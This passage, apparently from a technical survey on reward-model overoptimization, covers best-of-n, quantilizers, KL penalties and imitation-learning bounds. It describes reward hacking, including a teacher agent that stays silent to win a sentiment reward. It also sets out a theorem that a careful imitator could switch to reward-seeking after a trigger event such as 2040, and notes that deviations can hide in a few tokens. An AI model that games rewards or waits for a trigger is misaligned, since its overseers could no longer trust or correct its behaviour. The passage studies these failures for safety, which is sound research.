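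Samples provide little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and would raise its average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails would allow large gains in reward for a small KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed total score suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

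If errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, overoptimization would not happen, but the gold-model experiments plainly show it. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on utility. Their example shows how little dependence is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest, the mediocre outputs. The proxy is right on average at every level of utility, and its errors are light-tailed. But almost all of the highest-scoring outputs are mediocre ones with large positive errors, because the noise reaches high values far more often than utility does. With independent noise, the average utility of the selected outputs would grow without limit as the threshold rises. Here it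 approaches only 1, the top of the mediocre range. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better mediocre outputs need smaller errors to pass a high threshold, so selection favors them.

A reward model can be unbiased and produce scores that look normal, yet still make errors large enough to lift mediocre outputs above the best ones. Developers therefore need to check the size of the errors too. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL term alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards.

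### Why best-of-n gets worse past some n

A reward model's average error is easier to measure than its rare, large errors. Let ε² be the average squared difference between the proxy reward and the true reward over the reference model's outputs. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much true reward a designer can secure by sampling from the reference model when only ε is known.

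The answer depends on coverage, which is the ratio of a good policy's probability for an output to the reference model's, averaged over the good policy's outputs. Suppose a reference model answers a mathematics question correctly 1% of the time. A policy that always gives one of its correct answers, in the original proportions, makes each of them 100 times as likely, so its coverage is 100. Coverage is low when the reference model produces good outputs fairly often. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence from the previous section.

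Coverage matters because it controls how much the errors can grow. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error over a policy's outputs is at most

√(coverage · ε²)

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much better than this. For any method, there are rewards with error ε on which it falls short of a policy with coverage C by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²). A better reference model therefore makes the same reward model safer to use, because the optimized model doesn't have to move as far from it to reach good outputs.

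The coverage of best-of-n itself is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. With ε = 0.02 and rewards between 0 and 1, the average error could reach 0.14 at n = 100, 0.45 at n = 1,000 and 1 at n = 5,000, where the guarantee is worthless. A small n has the opposite problem, because the draws may contain no good output. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the total shortfall for rewards between 0 and 1 by

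C/n + √(n · ε²)

The sum falls and then rises as n grows. At the best n, the bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible bound shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model eight times as accurate therefore reduces the bound for best-of-n only by a factor of four. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n has a shortfall this large, so a better proof could not close the gap.

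Best-of-n does better when the good policy has a low maximum density ratio, not just a low average one. With the right n, it then matches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. Even then, the guarantee eventually gets worse as n grows, and the n at which this starts may be unknown for a particular prompt.

### Pessimism by rejection sampling

The single number n both limits the errors and determines how thoroughly the system searches. Huang and colleagues separate these two roles with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It is pessimistic in that it distrusts high scores on outputs that the reference rarely produces. Its target is the policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence:

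π(y) = ρ(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The system draws n outputs and uses their scores to estimate λ. An output's weight is (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The system then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

Pessimism weights outputs linearly in the reward, whereas the KL-penalized optimum weights them exponentially. If rewards have range R, no output can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty. In the example with three plans for raising a share price, pessimism at β = 0.1 gives forgery a probability of 1.0% and an average reward of 0.39. A tilted distribution with the same average reward forges accounts 3.5% of the time. Pessimism's advantage is that it controls the average error. It is not the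 best choice for a designer who cares only about the worst-case ratio, because a quantilizer with the same probability of forgery would have an average reward of 0.60.

With β proportional to ε/√C, the method's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds however many samples the system draws, since extra draws only make it follow the target more closely. Because the density ratio is small, sampling takes only about R/β draws.

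The researchers tested it on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with several reference models and reward models. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single sample, for the smallest and the largest of the reward models:

| Reference model | Smallest reward model: best-of-8,192 | Pessimism | Largest reward model: best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
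| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than not selecting at all. Pessimism prevented this loss, but for the two Phi models it did almost no better than not selecting. With the strong reward model, best-of-n did as well as pessimism or better, and for Mistral-7B it did much better.

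The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers picked the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that the two perform similarly when n is also well chosen. They think this is because answers in these tests are either right or wrong. A policy that picks at random among the correct answers gives them all the same density ratio, so its average ratio equals its maximum, and best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case. In theory, pessimism should have a larger advantage on graded tasks, such as judging whole proofs, which the researchers leave to later work. The results do support pessimism as a safeguard when a developer does not know how good the reward model is.

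### Finding the peak

If more selection eventually makes the outputs worse, a developer can also try to stop at the right point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares overoptimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper uses the term "hedging" for choosing a weaker setting than the one that maximizes the proxy.

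For best-of-n, let v(u) be the average true reward of outputs at rank u, the share of the reference distribution that scores lower. Setting the derivative of the average true reward with respect to n to zero gives

∫ v(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u from 0 to 1

The factor 1 + n · ln u is positive only for ranks above exp(−1/n), which is about the top 1% at n = 100. Increasing n moves probability to those ranks from the ones below. At the best n, therefore, the weighted average true reward of outputs in roughly the top 1/n is no higher than that of the outputs they would replace. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the equation for this condition, or a similar equation for soft best-of-n. It needs true rewards for a sample of outputs, and people or a more expensive model might provide them.

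The search for a single best setting rests on a theorem that the true reward either changes in one direction or has exactly one turning point. The paper states this theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose outputs are good if their proxy rank is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-5 then returns a good output 60% of the time, best-of-30 27%, best-of-250 70% and best-of-5,000 less than 1%. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if v(u) has at most one peak. A developer should therefore check the whole curve before trusting one solution of the equation.

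Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ and returns the highest-scoring sample. When the proxy reward is an output's rank, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. A developer can therefore imitate KL-penalized training at many strengths without training a model for each. No output becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely, since that is the average number of draws. The improvement over ordinary best-of-n is small, though, because best-of-n is already close to the tilted distribution for rewards of this kind. Best-of-Poisson also overoptimizes as μ grows.

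One test used 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and a proxy that was correct except among the top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant worse quality. When the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-n at its best temperature got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at about 50 samples. This shows what hedging can achieve when the designer knows the true reward and the error has a simple form.

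A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some training sets, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased, tuning n, μ or the temperature kept it at or near its peak. This tuning maximizes average quality on the calibration sample, so it would not protect against a harm too rare to appear there. For proxies that disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and sample from the reference model.

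## When the base model differs from the people it imitates

Every limit discussed so far is relative to a reference distribution, so it can keep a model close to people only if harmful actions are about as rare under the reference as they are among people. Even if the reference is the base model with no later tuning, pretraining gives less assurance of this than the model's low error on human text suggests.

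### Why a good fit is not enough

Pretraining makes a model assign high probability to text that people wrote. This amounts to minimizing KL(τ ‖ ρ), where τ is the demonstrators' distribution and ρ is the base model's. A KL penalty then keeps KL(π ‖ ρ) small for the optimized model π. Safety requires KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but it can be large even when the other two divergences are small.

Cohen and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. Suppose the demonstrators never forge accounts, but the base model does so 1% of the time. KL(τ ‖ ρ) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the base model is an excellent fit. If the optimized model is identical to the base model, KL(π ‖ ρ) is zero. Yet KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite, because the optimized model sometimes forges accounts, which has probability zero under τ.

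Such an error barely raises the training loss if the situation is rare. If the situation comes up in one training document in a million, a 1% chance of forgery there adds about 10⁻⁸ nats to the average loss per document. But an optimizer can use its whole KL budget when the situation arises, and half a nat is enough to raise the chance of forgery from 1% to 22%.

Robotics researchers use the same training objective when they fit a policy to recorded demonstrations. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that such a policy may invent actions in states that the demonstrations don't cover. One mistake can lead to such a state, where more mistakes follow. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a 2010 result for tasks with T steps. If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in situations that demonstrators reach, it may make as many as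 T²ε errors when it acts alone. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, that is ten errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for smooth policies without memory, the error in some control problems can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the training loss is small.

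### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to an ideal learner, so a better learner would not solve the problem. A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave, weights each by its prior probability and its fit to the data, and uses the weighted average of their predictions. In the version they study, called Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs for making predictions, and a program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). Nobody can run this procedure, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded reasoning.

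Take any hypothesis ν about accountants. A second program, ν′, can run ν until some event E happens and from then on pursue the highest possible reward. E might be the start of the year 2040. The second program is longer than the first by at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that describes x, U is the reward function, u is a number that determines when the search for a good policy can stop, and d is a small constant that covers the rest of the code. The prior weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.

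Before 2040, the two programs make identical predictions, so no record of how accountants behaved can change the ratio of their weights. When 2040 begins, hypotheses that switch to pursuing reward have a combined weight of at least 2^(−Δ). For any sequence of actions from then on,

ρ(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π\*(actions)

where π\* is the reward-seeking policy. Taking logarithms gives

KL(π\* ‖ ρ) ≤ Δ · ln 2

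The bound in the paper is about twice as large, but its proof supports this one.

If Δ is 20 bits, the KL divergence is limited to 14 nats, whether the agent takes a thousand actions or a billion. This limit stays fixed because the imitator learns from what the agent does. After a few reward-seeking actions, the switching hypotheses fit better, so the imitator assigns more probability to further reward-seeking. An agent can also imitate people until E happens, keeping its KL budget for that moment.

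The argument doesn't depend on the demonstrators' honesty. Whether the result is dangerous depends on two further assumptions that Cohen and colleagues state: only harmful strategies earn near-maximal reward, and the agent is clever enough to find them. The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy fits within a certain budget, not that training will reach it. The size of Δ is unknown because it depends on the programming language. If Δ were 100 bits, the limit would be 69 nats, so a budget of 10 or 20 nats might still exclude the policy.

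### Why more data barely helps

With more training data, fewer simple events are unprecedented. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Their proof uses events of the form "step number T arrives", because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. On its own, the proof is weak support for a practical worry, since the simplest such step could be extremely far in the future. But a fairly simple step is always nearby. A history of t steps will reach another power of two by the time it doubles in length, and writing down the exponent takes only about log₂(log₂ t) bits. Squaring the length of the history adds one bit, or 0.69 nats.

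Cohen and colleagues conclude that more data affects the bound only by making new events more complex. This seems slightly too strong, because the term K(u) can also grow with the data. To stop the search close to the best policy, u has to match the tiny probability that the imitator gave to the entire history so far. If that probability is 2^(−N), describing it generally takes about log₂ N bits, or 40 bits when N is a trillion. Cohen and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that patterns in how well the imitator predicts could shorten the description. Even without such patterns, doubling the data adds only about one bit.

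### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real system with the experiment described earlier, in which a teacher agent rewarded for a student's positive sentiment learned to stay silent. The base model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference for the teacher. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1. A cheerful reply could score nearly 1 but used many of the conversation's tokens, while an empty one scored 0.5 and used hardly any.

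The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once an agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and raised the budget gradually during training. They ran three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

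Besides falling silent, the agents with 20 nats switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. The agents with 10 nats could not afford the change in spacing and could not make every reply empty, but they spent almost all of their budget moving in that direction. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more optimized teacher won:

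| Judged as | 20 nats against base model | 10 nats against base model | 20 nats against 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 17.7% ± 4.3 |
| More complex or unpredictable | 4.0% ± 2.2 | 29.0% ± 5.1 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Doubling the conversation's length made the agents with 20 nats silent more often but had little effect on how often those with 10 nats were silent.

None of this directly measures the distance from people, because nobody has the demonstrators' distribution. Cohen and colleagues estimate it indirectly. If an agent always shows a behaviour, and this adds 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference model, the behaviour has a probability of about one in 22,000 under that model. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right,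 the agent is further from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible but unproven. Web text may include blank worksheets and badly copied transcripts, and the agents with 10 nats were silent only some of the time, which weakens the inference for them.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested. In the theorem, near-optimal policies are simple because "search for the highest reward" is a short program. In the experiment, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, and it happens to score well. The result does support the rest of the mechanism, in which an optimizer can incur a one-time penalty to move a language model into a simple pattern, and the model's own predictions then keep it there.

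### Imitators that are too certain

Neural networks can also make the opposite error. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues fitted networks to expert demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks predicted a normal distribution over movements, and its variance fell almost to zero away from the demonstrated states, where the networks should have been least certain.

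A KL penalty towards such a reference becomes very large. The KL divergence between two normal distributions includes the squared difference between their means divided by twice the reference's variance. If the means differ by 0.1, this term is 0.5 nats when the reference has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 50 nats when it has a standard deviation of 0.01. The agent then has to copy what is little more than a guess, and training becomes slow and unstable.

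Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a Gaussian process, a kind of model whose uncertainty increases away from its data. Their agents learned much better because the penalty was now weak in unfamiliar states, but the theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives reason to worry about a weak penalty there. A suitably uncertain reference avoids the overconfidence that holds an agent to arbitrary behaviour in new situations, but it also lets the agent do things that people never would. Language models choose among tokens instead of predicting normal distributions, so the robotics result doesn't show which of these problems they have, though Mixtral at least gave some probability to a teacher staying silent.

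### Whether selection escapes the problem

A maximum-ratio bound caps each output's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under the base model, even where the base model is mistaken. If people never forge accounts in some new situation but the base model occasionally does, neither best-of-n nor a quantilizer has a finite bound relative to people, because any multiple of people's zero probability is still zero. Jermyn worries that enough sampling will eventually draw an answer from something inhuman, which is also a concern about the improbable part of the base model's distribution.

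Selection's advantage is that its multiplier is usually small. As calculated earlier, best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats, and generating that many conversations to use one would be far too expensive for an ordinary product.

This comparison was calculated, not tested experimentally, since Cohen and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning. Two policies at the same KL divergence can also behave differently. But a rough estimate for the teacher supports the same conclusion. If a wholly silent conversation has a log-probability of −20 nats under the base model, its probability is about two in a billion, and best-of-100 over whole conversations would return one in at most about one of every five million runs.

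Selecting at every turn would lose most of this protection, because the improbability of silence comes mainly from the first few turns. Suppose silence has a log-probability of −4 nats at each of the first five turns. At each of these turns, the base model then stays silent 1.8% of the time, and best-of-100 would choose silence 84% of the time if its scorer rated silence highest.

### An imitator that asks for help

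Averaging over hypotheses is what lets a careful imitator assign probability to acts that the demonstrators would never commit. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average with a minimum, using the imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed. Suppose two equally credible hypotheses about the accountants remain:

| Plan | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
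| Ordinary plan | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Very good plan | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Forged accounts | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Ask a demonstrator | | | | 0.10 |

The imitator chooses each plan with the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities add up to 0.9, so the imitator asks a demonstrator what to do the other 10% of the time. It asks more often when the hypotheses disagree more.

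To decide which hypotheses are credible, the imitator ranks them by their current weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis always stays in the set. The minimum, written ν_α, can then never exceed the demonstrators' own probability:

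ν_α(y) ≤ τ(y)

It follows that KL(π ‖ τ) ≤ KL(π ‖ ν_α). A policy π that stays within a KL budget relative to the pessimistic imitator ν_α also stays within that budget relative to the people τ, so it cannot do anything they would never do.

The inequality would also fix the problem with best-of-n sampling. If we draw n outputs from the pessimistic imitator and return one, no output is more than n times as likely as it is under the demonstrators. A KL budget can still allow a large relative increase in the probability of acts that people rarely commit.

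Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step, the sum of θ³ over all future steps is finite. In their toy example, an agent at a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator considers 531,441 hypotheses about her choices. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked her an average of about 487 times, or around 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left the agency. The proven limit is much looser, since with equal prior weights it allows the sum of θ³ to reach about 10⁵⁰.

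The guarantee holds only if one hypothesis matches the demonstrators exactly, and the designer has to choose α without knowing that hypothesis's prior weight. Computing the minimum over all credible programs is also intractable, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their proposal on a language model. An ensemble of neural networks might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend using an ensemble where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. The proposal also relies on a demonstrator who is available and knows what to do in the new situation. Cohen and colleagues expect the proposal to limit how far a system can surpass people.

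Other researchers have proved results about agents that ask for help but don't have to imitate. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) starts from the fact that most learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour, which works only if no mistake is irreparable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for settings where mistakes can be permanent. The agent can question a mentor and apply the answers to similar states. Its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than its running time, so the average of each per step approaches zero.

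### Agreement between several models

A more practical method, related to the minimum, compares whole models instead of hypotheses. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes that output's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

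Suppose two honest models assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) to the ordinary plan, the very good plan and forgery, while a corrupted third model assigns (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). With s = 2, the algorithm averages the two smallest probabilities for each plan, which gives 0.45, 0.1 and 0. It therefore never returns forgery. It has a 55% chance of returning one of the other plans in each round, so with five rounds it abstains 1.8% of the time. In general, its risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever counts as harmful.

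Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the algorithm mostly abstains. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify and exclude the models that are unsafe for a given task.

Consensus works best against a fault in a minority of the models, such as a hidden backdoor. But if every careful imitator gives some credence to simple behaviour that people never show, models trained on similar text will tend to share that error, and agreement between them will not remove it. The pessimistic imitator avoids the error because, under one of its hypotheses, the demonstrators would never behave that way.

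### Where a trusted distribution comes from

Even a perfect copy of the demonstrators is only as safe as they are. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask how a designer would obtain the trusted distribution that a quantilizer needs and estimate its average error. Without a good estimate, they note, a designer can keep increasing the optimization and see performance improve until the system fails, possibly without warning. They add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

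The usual answer is that people's behaviour is safe enough. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a version of this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rejecting six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction. Their view is compatible with the theorem about KL penalties. If an imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to some disastrous act, the act stays that unlikely as long as nothing optimizes the imitator's output, though a system that acts billions of times would still be likely to commit it. It is harder to know what people would do in the imitator's position. There are no records of anyone who could easily have taken control of everyone else, so we can't infer much about that situation from the training data or from general trust in people.

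A model trained on recent web text learns to imitate other AI systems as well as people, and those systems have often been optimized for some reward. Suppose such systems wrote 10% of the business plans in the training data and recommended forgery in 1% of theirs, while people never recommended it. A perfect imitator would then recommend forgery in one of every 1,000 plans. If the prompt indicates that an AI wrote the plan, the rate rises to one in 100, because the model is then imitating only the AI-written plans.

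Developers usually prompt a deployed model to act as an AI assistant, so the most relevant examples in its training data may be other assistants and fictional AIs. Tice and colleagues found that an ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time when asked what an AI would do in their test scenarios. If a model starts at that rate, a system that can make an output up to 2.3 times as likely could choose the misaligned option every time, since 2.3 times 45% is more than 100%.

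## Repetition, distillation and a moving reference

The maximum-ratio bounds of 1/q for a quantilizer and n for best-of-n sampling apply to a single choice from a fixed reference distribution. But an agent makes many choices in a row, and developers often train a model in several stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The bounds can then multiply across choices or stages.

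### One choice and many

Suppose an agent makes T choices in a row and quantilizes each of them. Given what came before, every action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the reference. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so

π(sequence) / ρ(sequence) ≤ (1/q)ᵀ

With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the limit is a factor of ten billion, and an agent can reach it. For example, a fraud might take ten small steps, such as booking an expense in the wrong quarter. If accountants who have taken the earlier steps take the next one 10% of the time, they complete the fraud once in ten billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer completes it every time if the proxy reward ranks each next step highest.

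The growth is smaller when only part of the sequence is unlikely, because no probability can exceed one. Suppose accountants take the first step once in a million attempts and then continue with probability one half at each of the other nine steps, so that they complete the fraud about twice in a billion attempts. The quantilizer takes the first step at most once in 100,000 attempts but may then always continue, so the fraud can become about 5,000 times as likely.

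Separate tasks are much less worrying. If people cause some harm in one task in a million, they cause 0.001 harms on average over 1,000 tasks, and a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 0.01. Expected harm adds up over tasks, so the limit stays at ten times the human level however many tasks there are. This holds only if a choice in one task doesn't change the situation in the next. An agent that leaves notes for itself, or edits code that later tasks run, breaks this condition.

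### Limits per token, per step and per episode

To keep the density ratio of a whole episode below 100, a designer could limit each of ten steps to a ratio of 1.58, or each of 1,000 tokens to 1.0046. Limits this tight leave little room for useful optimization, since the agent can hardly change any single decision, even if it leaves all the others unchanged.

Choosing the best of 100 complete episodes gives the same guarantee and allows the full factor of 100 on one decision. But the system has to run all 100 and discard 99. This works for drafts and simulations but not for an agent that has already sent emails or made payments. Such an agent could choose among complete plans instead, but the bound would then cover only the plan, not what the agent does when something unexpected happens.

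A KL penalty usually adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an episode, so the deviation can be concentrated in a few tokens. The teacher agent that learned to stay silent used much of its KL budget in the first few turns. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a reasoning model's output into short decisions, such as whether to revise an answer, and the long stretches of text between them. Changing a decision adds a small penalty that doesn't depend on the length of those stretches, but changing how the model writes them adds a penalty that grows with their length. For example, raising the probability of a one-token decision from 1% to 50% adds about 1.6 nats, while shifting 500 tokens by an average of 0.01 nats each adds 5.

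*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the reward depends only on whether a model's final answer agrees with the majority of its sampled answers. The model can get this reward with the smallest token-level penalty by changing the few tokens of the answer and leaving the reasoning as it was. The text would then read much like the reference model's, but the reasoning might not support the answer. An agent's decision to do something harmful could also take only a few tokens, so a modest total KL divergence doesn't show that its decisions have hardly changed.

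### Training a model to imitate selection

Distillation trains a model to produce in one sample the kind of output that selection picked from n, so developers can avoid drawing n outputs for every answer.

The simplest version is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A developer draws n answers to each training prompt, keeps the one with the highest proxy reward and trains the model to predict it token by token. If B is the best-of-n distribution, this training minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(B ‖ π). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is exactly B. But when Gui and colleagues tried it with a small model, they saw only a marginal improvement over the reference.

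Their own method, BoNBoN, also learns from the worst of the n answers. Under best-of-n, the log of the best answer's density ratio exceeds that of the worst answer by an average of

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is about 18 nats. Gui and colleagues train the model towards this difference, so there is no penalty strength to tune. But a model can also reach the difference by making both the best and worst answers less likely, as long as the worst answer's probability falls more. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the data, which tended to be very long in their experiments. They prevented this by also training on the best answers directly, with a weight of 0.005 so that both parts contributed about equally. The combination came closer to best-of-n than either part alone.

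Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, a paper from Google DeepMind, start from another property of best-of-n. Its density at rank u is proportional to

uⁿ⁻¹ = exp((n − 1) · ln u)

This is a tilted distribution with ln u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective, apart from a small correction when individual outputs have high probability. Moving an output from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises this reward by 0.69, while moving it from the 98th to the 99th raises it by only 0.01. The method therefore mainly avoids bad outputs, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it harder to exploit.

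BOND minimizes a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the model and B, known as the Jeffreys divergence. It reduces the forward divergence by training on winners and the reverse divergence by reinforcement learning with the log-rank reward. In a summarization test, weighting the two equally made both divergences small, which minimizing either one alone did not.

None of these methods preserves the maximum-ratio bound exactly. Best-of-100 can raise an output's probability from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. A distilled model that produces this output 1% of the time, and otherwise matches best-of-100, has a forward KL divergence from best-of-100 of 0.01 nats and a reverse KL divergence of 0.036 nats. A developer would normally consider this an excellent fit. The distilled model also has to extrapolate to prompts outside its training set, while best-of-n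 applies the same rule to each new prompt.

One practical advantage of rejection-sampling fine-tuning is that developers can read and filter the winning answers before training on them. They can remove any forged accounts they find, but a set of a few thousand answers will probably not include a one-in-10,000 event.

### Rounds of selection multiply

Distillation also makes it cheap to select again. Suppose a model has learned best-of-n perfectly. One of its outputs has an original rank below u with probability uⁿ. The best of m outputs from this model has a rank below u only if all m do, which happens with probability

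(uⁿ)ᵐ = uᵐⁿ

This is the distribution of best-of-mn on the original reference, so five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,024 but take 20 samples per training prompt instead of 1,024. Each round moves the model 0.64 nats from the previous one. These KL divergences add up to 3.2 nats, but the final model is 5.9 nats from the original, so adding them doesn't give the total distance. Multiplying the maximum ratios for the five rounds does give the correct limit, 4^5 = 1,024.

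Sessa and colleagues use this property deliberately. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, repeatedly distils best-of-2 from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the model's own recent weights. For each prompt it needs one answer from the model and two from the anchor. With perfect learning, ten rounds would amount to best-of-1,024 and twenty to about best-of-a-million. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats of divergence from the original reference, so the divergence should grow steadily. In tests on Google's Gemma 7B model the growth was linear, and J-BOND got more reward at a given divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning with any of four penalty strengths.

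Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't require choosing n or a penalty strength in advance. For safety this is a drawback, because the length of the run then determines how far the model can move from its reference. The compute needed for sampling keeps ordinary best-of-n near its reference, but with repeated distillation the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the effective n.

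Developers can also run best-of-n on a model already trained with a KL penalty. In the example with three plans for raising a share price, the probability of forging accounts is 0.1% under the reference, 0.6% under the tilted distribution at β = 0.5, and 5.8% with best-of-10 on top of that. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a model for use with best-of-n and reports win rates 8–12% better than methods that ignore the later selection. Its KL penalty covers the trained model before selection, so the system people use is further from the reference than the penalty indicates.

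Selection compounds in the same way when a developer repeatedly relabels a model's own outputs and retrains on them, if the threshold rises each time. Suppose that in each round the developer labels the best tenth of the outputs as good, trains on the labels and samples with the "good" token. Three perfect rounds select the top 0.1% of the original distribution. If the threshold stays fixed, a perfect second round changes nothing, because every output already passes.

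A scorer that gives the same text different scores on different runs can still cause drift under a fixed threshold. If harmless text passes 95% of the time and politely worded scams always pass, each round multiplies the ratio of scams to harmless text by 1/0.95. After twenty rounds, the ratio is about 2.8 times its starting value.

### A penalty that follows the model

A KL penalty compounds too if its reference moves. Suppose each stage of training reaches its exact optimum, and the resulting model becomes the reference for the next stage. With the same reward r and penalty β throughout, two stages give

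π₁(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) = ρ(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

After m stages the exponent is m · r(y)/β. Both *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) note that the result is the same as one stage against the original reference with penalty β/m. The limit on the density ratio rises from exp(R/β) to exp(mR/β), where R is the range of the reward.

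The table applies this to the three plans, with β = 0.5 at every stage.

| Stage | Probability of forgery | KL from the previous stage (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
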